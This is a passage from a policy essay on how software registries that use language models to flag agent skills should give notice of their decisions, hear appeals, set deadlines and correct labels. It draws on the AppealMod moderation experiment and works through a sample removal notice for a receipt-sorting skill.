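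An appeal differs from the experiments mainly because the developer takes part. The radiologists had to notice a mistake by themselves, but an appeal reviewer hears from someone with a strong motive to find it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly argues that the central question for oversight in general is whether the person affected has an opportunity to understand and question the decision.

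The order in which the reviewer sees things probably matters too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation also reduces overreliance. An appeal reviewer could therefore start with the files and a neutral question, such as "Which server receives the log folder, and who chooses it?", and open the model's verdict only after answering. Nobody seems to have tested this on skill appeals. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studied people checking an AI system that is usually right, reports that giving them useful help is difficult.

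A second language model could answer the same question more cheaply, but it can be misled in much the same way. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change a model's verdict even when the model could inspect the evidence itself. A model that assists with appeals shouldn't see the first verdict either, and a person should still make the decision when a product or account is at stake.

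Platforms can measure whether their human reviewers judge appeals independently. The EDPS checklist recommends workload limits, a record of every override, and occasional planted errors. If a registry slipped 50 verdicts it knew to be wrong into the appeals queue and its reviewers upheld 40 of them, the appeal would be close to a formality. A low override rate alone wouldn't prove this, because the model might be right most of the time. A token check may also have legal consequences. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), cites EU guidance that a company can't escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement".

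### Can people keep up with the appeals?

People couldn't review every skill on ClawHub at a reasonable cost. At 20 minutes each, the 67,453 skills in OpenClaw's dataset would take about 22,500 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Appeals are a much smaller task. Suppose publishers appealed 5% of the 25,504 suspicious verdicts and half of the 206 malicious ones:

*0.05 × 25,504 + 0.5 × 206 ≈ 1,378 appeals*

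At 20 minutes each, those appeals would take about 460 hours. The appeal rates and the 20 minutes are guesses, but even if the total were three times as high, one person could clear the backlog in less than a year.

A registry may be able to reduce the work further by asking more of the people who appeal. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit. The community had over 29 million members and, in 2021, eight moderators. Anyone permanently banned could appeal with a single sentence, which the moderators then had to investigate.

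For four months in 2022, a program randomly split 880 banned users into two groups when they appealed. Appeals from the control group went straight to the moderators. In the other group, a bot sent each user a form and hid the appeal from the moderators until the user completed the form. It asked users to copy out the reason for the ban, describe what they had done and why, explain the rule in their own words, and pick out which of five sample comments the community should allow. Half of the users who completed the form took less than five minutes.

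| | Normal appeal | Appeal with the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals the moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Share of those that received a reply | 60% | 80% |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form cut the moderators' queue by 70%, and they granted nearly as many appeals as without it. Of the users whose first messages were abusive, 9% finished the form, compared with 33% of the others. Users whose first messages resembled earlier successful appeals were more likely to finish it.

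Atreja and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the number of successful appeals, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the form kept some deserving users from winning their appeals. The success rate was 11.0% without the form and 9.5% with it. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points, which would halve the success rate, to a rise of about 2.5. The form was also available only in English, which may have discouraged some people with good cases.

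The form would need different questions for software. The moderators mostly wanted to know whether users understood what they had done wrong, which doesn't help a developer who has done nothing wrong. A registry should ask which statement in the notice is mistaken, and which line, file or document shows it. The form may also deter fewer bad actors now, because a language model can write a sincere-sounding answer in seconds. A request for specific evidence would be harder to satisfy with prose alone.

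The form can't make up for a bad notice, either. In an earlier trial, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned.

AppealMod also offers some evidence that small or volunteer-run registries can handle appeals with human reviewers, since eight volunteers were doing so for a community of millions. A registry can also limit the work, for example by refusing repeated appeals that add no new information, as a large repository of scientific papers does, according to its *Appealing a moderation decision* page. The Santa Clara Principles also set lower expectations for smaller and newer companies, taking account of their users, technical ability and money.

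A registry with no staff might be unable to hear appeals promptly. It could then limit its model to warnings and temporary blocks, and leave account terminations until a volunteer has time to review them. The EDPS checklist also suggests that if a system needs frequent human correction to avoid harm, its operator should fix it before using it.

### Deadlines and corrected labels

A right to appeal does little for developers if the answer comes after their customers have left. The Santa Clara Principles ask companies to publish a timeline and let users track their appeals, and the Platform Work Directive sets a two-week limit. The UK's competition regulator refused to impose deadlines on Apple and Google because some appeals depend on complicated facts. A deadline could allow for such cases by pausing while the platform waits for information from the developer, and by letting the platform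 extend it once if it explains why.

Missing the deadline must also have a consequence. A registry could withdraw a warning label until it has answered the appeal, but restoring suspected malware just because a reviewer was late would be reckless. Those appeals could go to someone more senior, and the registry could publish how many were overdue.

A successful appeal should also correct what the public sees. This right is partly an inference from the Platform Work Directive, which requires platforms to rectify decisions. A mistaken "Malicious" label can keep doing damage after the registry reverses it, because users, search engines and other catalogues may have copied it. The registry should replace the label, correct any data feed that carried it, and remove the mistake from the publisher's record so that it doesn't influence the next review.

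Some users might take a corrected label as a promise that the skill is safe, and a dishonest publisher could win an appeal and then upload something worse. The correction should therefore apply only to the exact files the reviewer examined, and the skill should get an ordinary label with no badge for winning the appeal.

### Matching the procedure to the harm

The four judgments don't need the same procedure. These are suggested minimums, and the time limits are matters of judgment that no experiment has tested.

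| Judgment | Before it takes effect | What the developer receives | Who decides an appeal | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | No hearing | Use of a model, rule, passage and cure | A new model run that considers the publisher's answer, then a person if the dispute continues | 14 days |
| Refusal | No hearing | The same | One person | 7 days |
| Removal | Immediate if users may be in danger; otherwise 3 days to answer | The same, plus the record of the review | One person who took no part in the decision | 4 days |
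| Account termination | 14 days to answer, with uploads frozen if necessary | The same for every violation, plus any link to another account | Two people who decide separately | 14 days |

The four-day deadline for removals is the benchmark Apple's auditors used for complaints. Using two reviewers for terminations follows the EDPS checklist, which recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions that seriously affect someone. Terminations can have a longer deadline because the developer can respond before losing the account.

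Explanation and appeal rights should depend on a judgment's effect, whatever the platform calls it. A "Malicious" verdict on ClawHub looks like a label but blocks the version, so it should carry the same rights as a removal. In the EU, a person would also have to supervise appeals against any label that counts as a restriction under the Digital Services Act, unless the platform is small.

The table may be unfair to some developers whose products never get published. A refused update usually leaves the old version on sale, but a company that has spent its savings on its first app may lose as much when that app is refused as others do when theirs is removed. Platforms could let such developers ask for priority. The UK code already gives special treatment to updates that only fix security problems, which stores shouldn't reject without a "strong and clear justification". The Santa Clara Principles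 suggest faster appeals for people who may be the target of an abusive takedown scheme, as Telegram's founder said he was.

### Two notices for the same removal

Suppose a registry's language model rechecks receipt-sorter, a published skill that reads scanned receipts and adds up a user's expenses. Line 31 of its instructions tells the agent to download a small program from the publisher's website and run it. The model decides that this breaks the registry's rules, and the registry removes the current version. A poor notice might read:

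> We removed your skill receipt-sorter because it violates our policy on malicious behaviour. Please read the policy, correct the problem and upload a new version.

The publisher can't tell whether the problem is the download, the access to financial documents or something else. They might delete half the skill's features and still leave line 31 in place. A better notice would be:

> Today we removed version 2.3 of receipt-sorter in all countries until further notice. Version 2.2 is still available. A language model found the problem during a routine check and decided on the removal. No person has reviewed that decision yet. Rule 4.2 bans skills that run programs we cannot inspect. Line 31 of SKILL.md tells the agent to download "receipt-reader" from your website and run it. You could replace that program at any time without sending us a new version. We have not found that the program is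 harmful. You can comply by including the program in the package, or by publishing its SHA-256 fingerprint in the skill and making the agent stop if the download does not match. If you think we are wrong, you can appeal free of charge within six months by telling us which statement is mistaken and which line or file shows it. A person who took no part in this decision will answer within four days. You can download the scanners' findings and the version of the model we used. If you are in the EU, you can also take the dispute to a certified settlement body.

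The better notice avoids calling the publisher malicious when the evidence shows only that the registry couldn't inspect a program.

In this case, the description of the fix shows the publisher that the model made a mistake. Line 33 already contains the program's fingerprint and an instruction for the agent to stop if the download doesn't match. The model quoted line 31 correctly but missed this safeguard. The publisher cites line 33 in the appeal and attaches the program.

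The reviewer starts with the files and a neutral question, whether the publisher could change the program without the registry noticing. The reviewer reads lines 31 to 33, downloads the program and confirms that its fingerprint matches. The match proves only that the program can't change, so the reviewer also scans it and finds nothing harmful. The reviewer then opens the model's verdict, finds no other objection, and restores version 2.3 on the third day.

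The registry replaces "Malicious" with "Review", because the skill still installs a program and users should know that. It removes the violation from the publisher's record and adds the skill to the examples it uses to test new models. If line 33 had only displayed a warning and then run the program anyway, the reviewer would have upheld the removal and explained why, so the publisher would have known which line to change.
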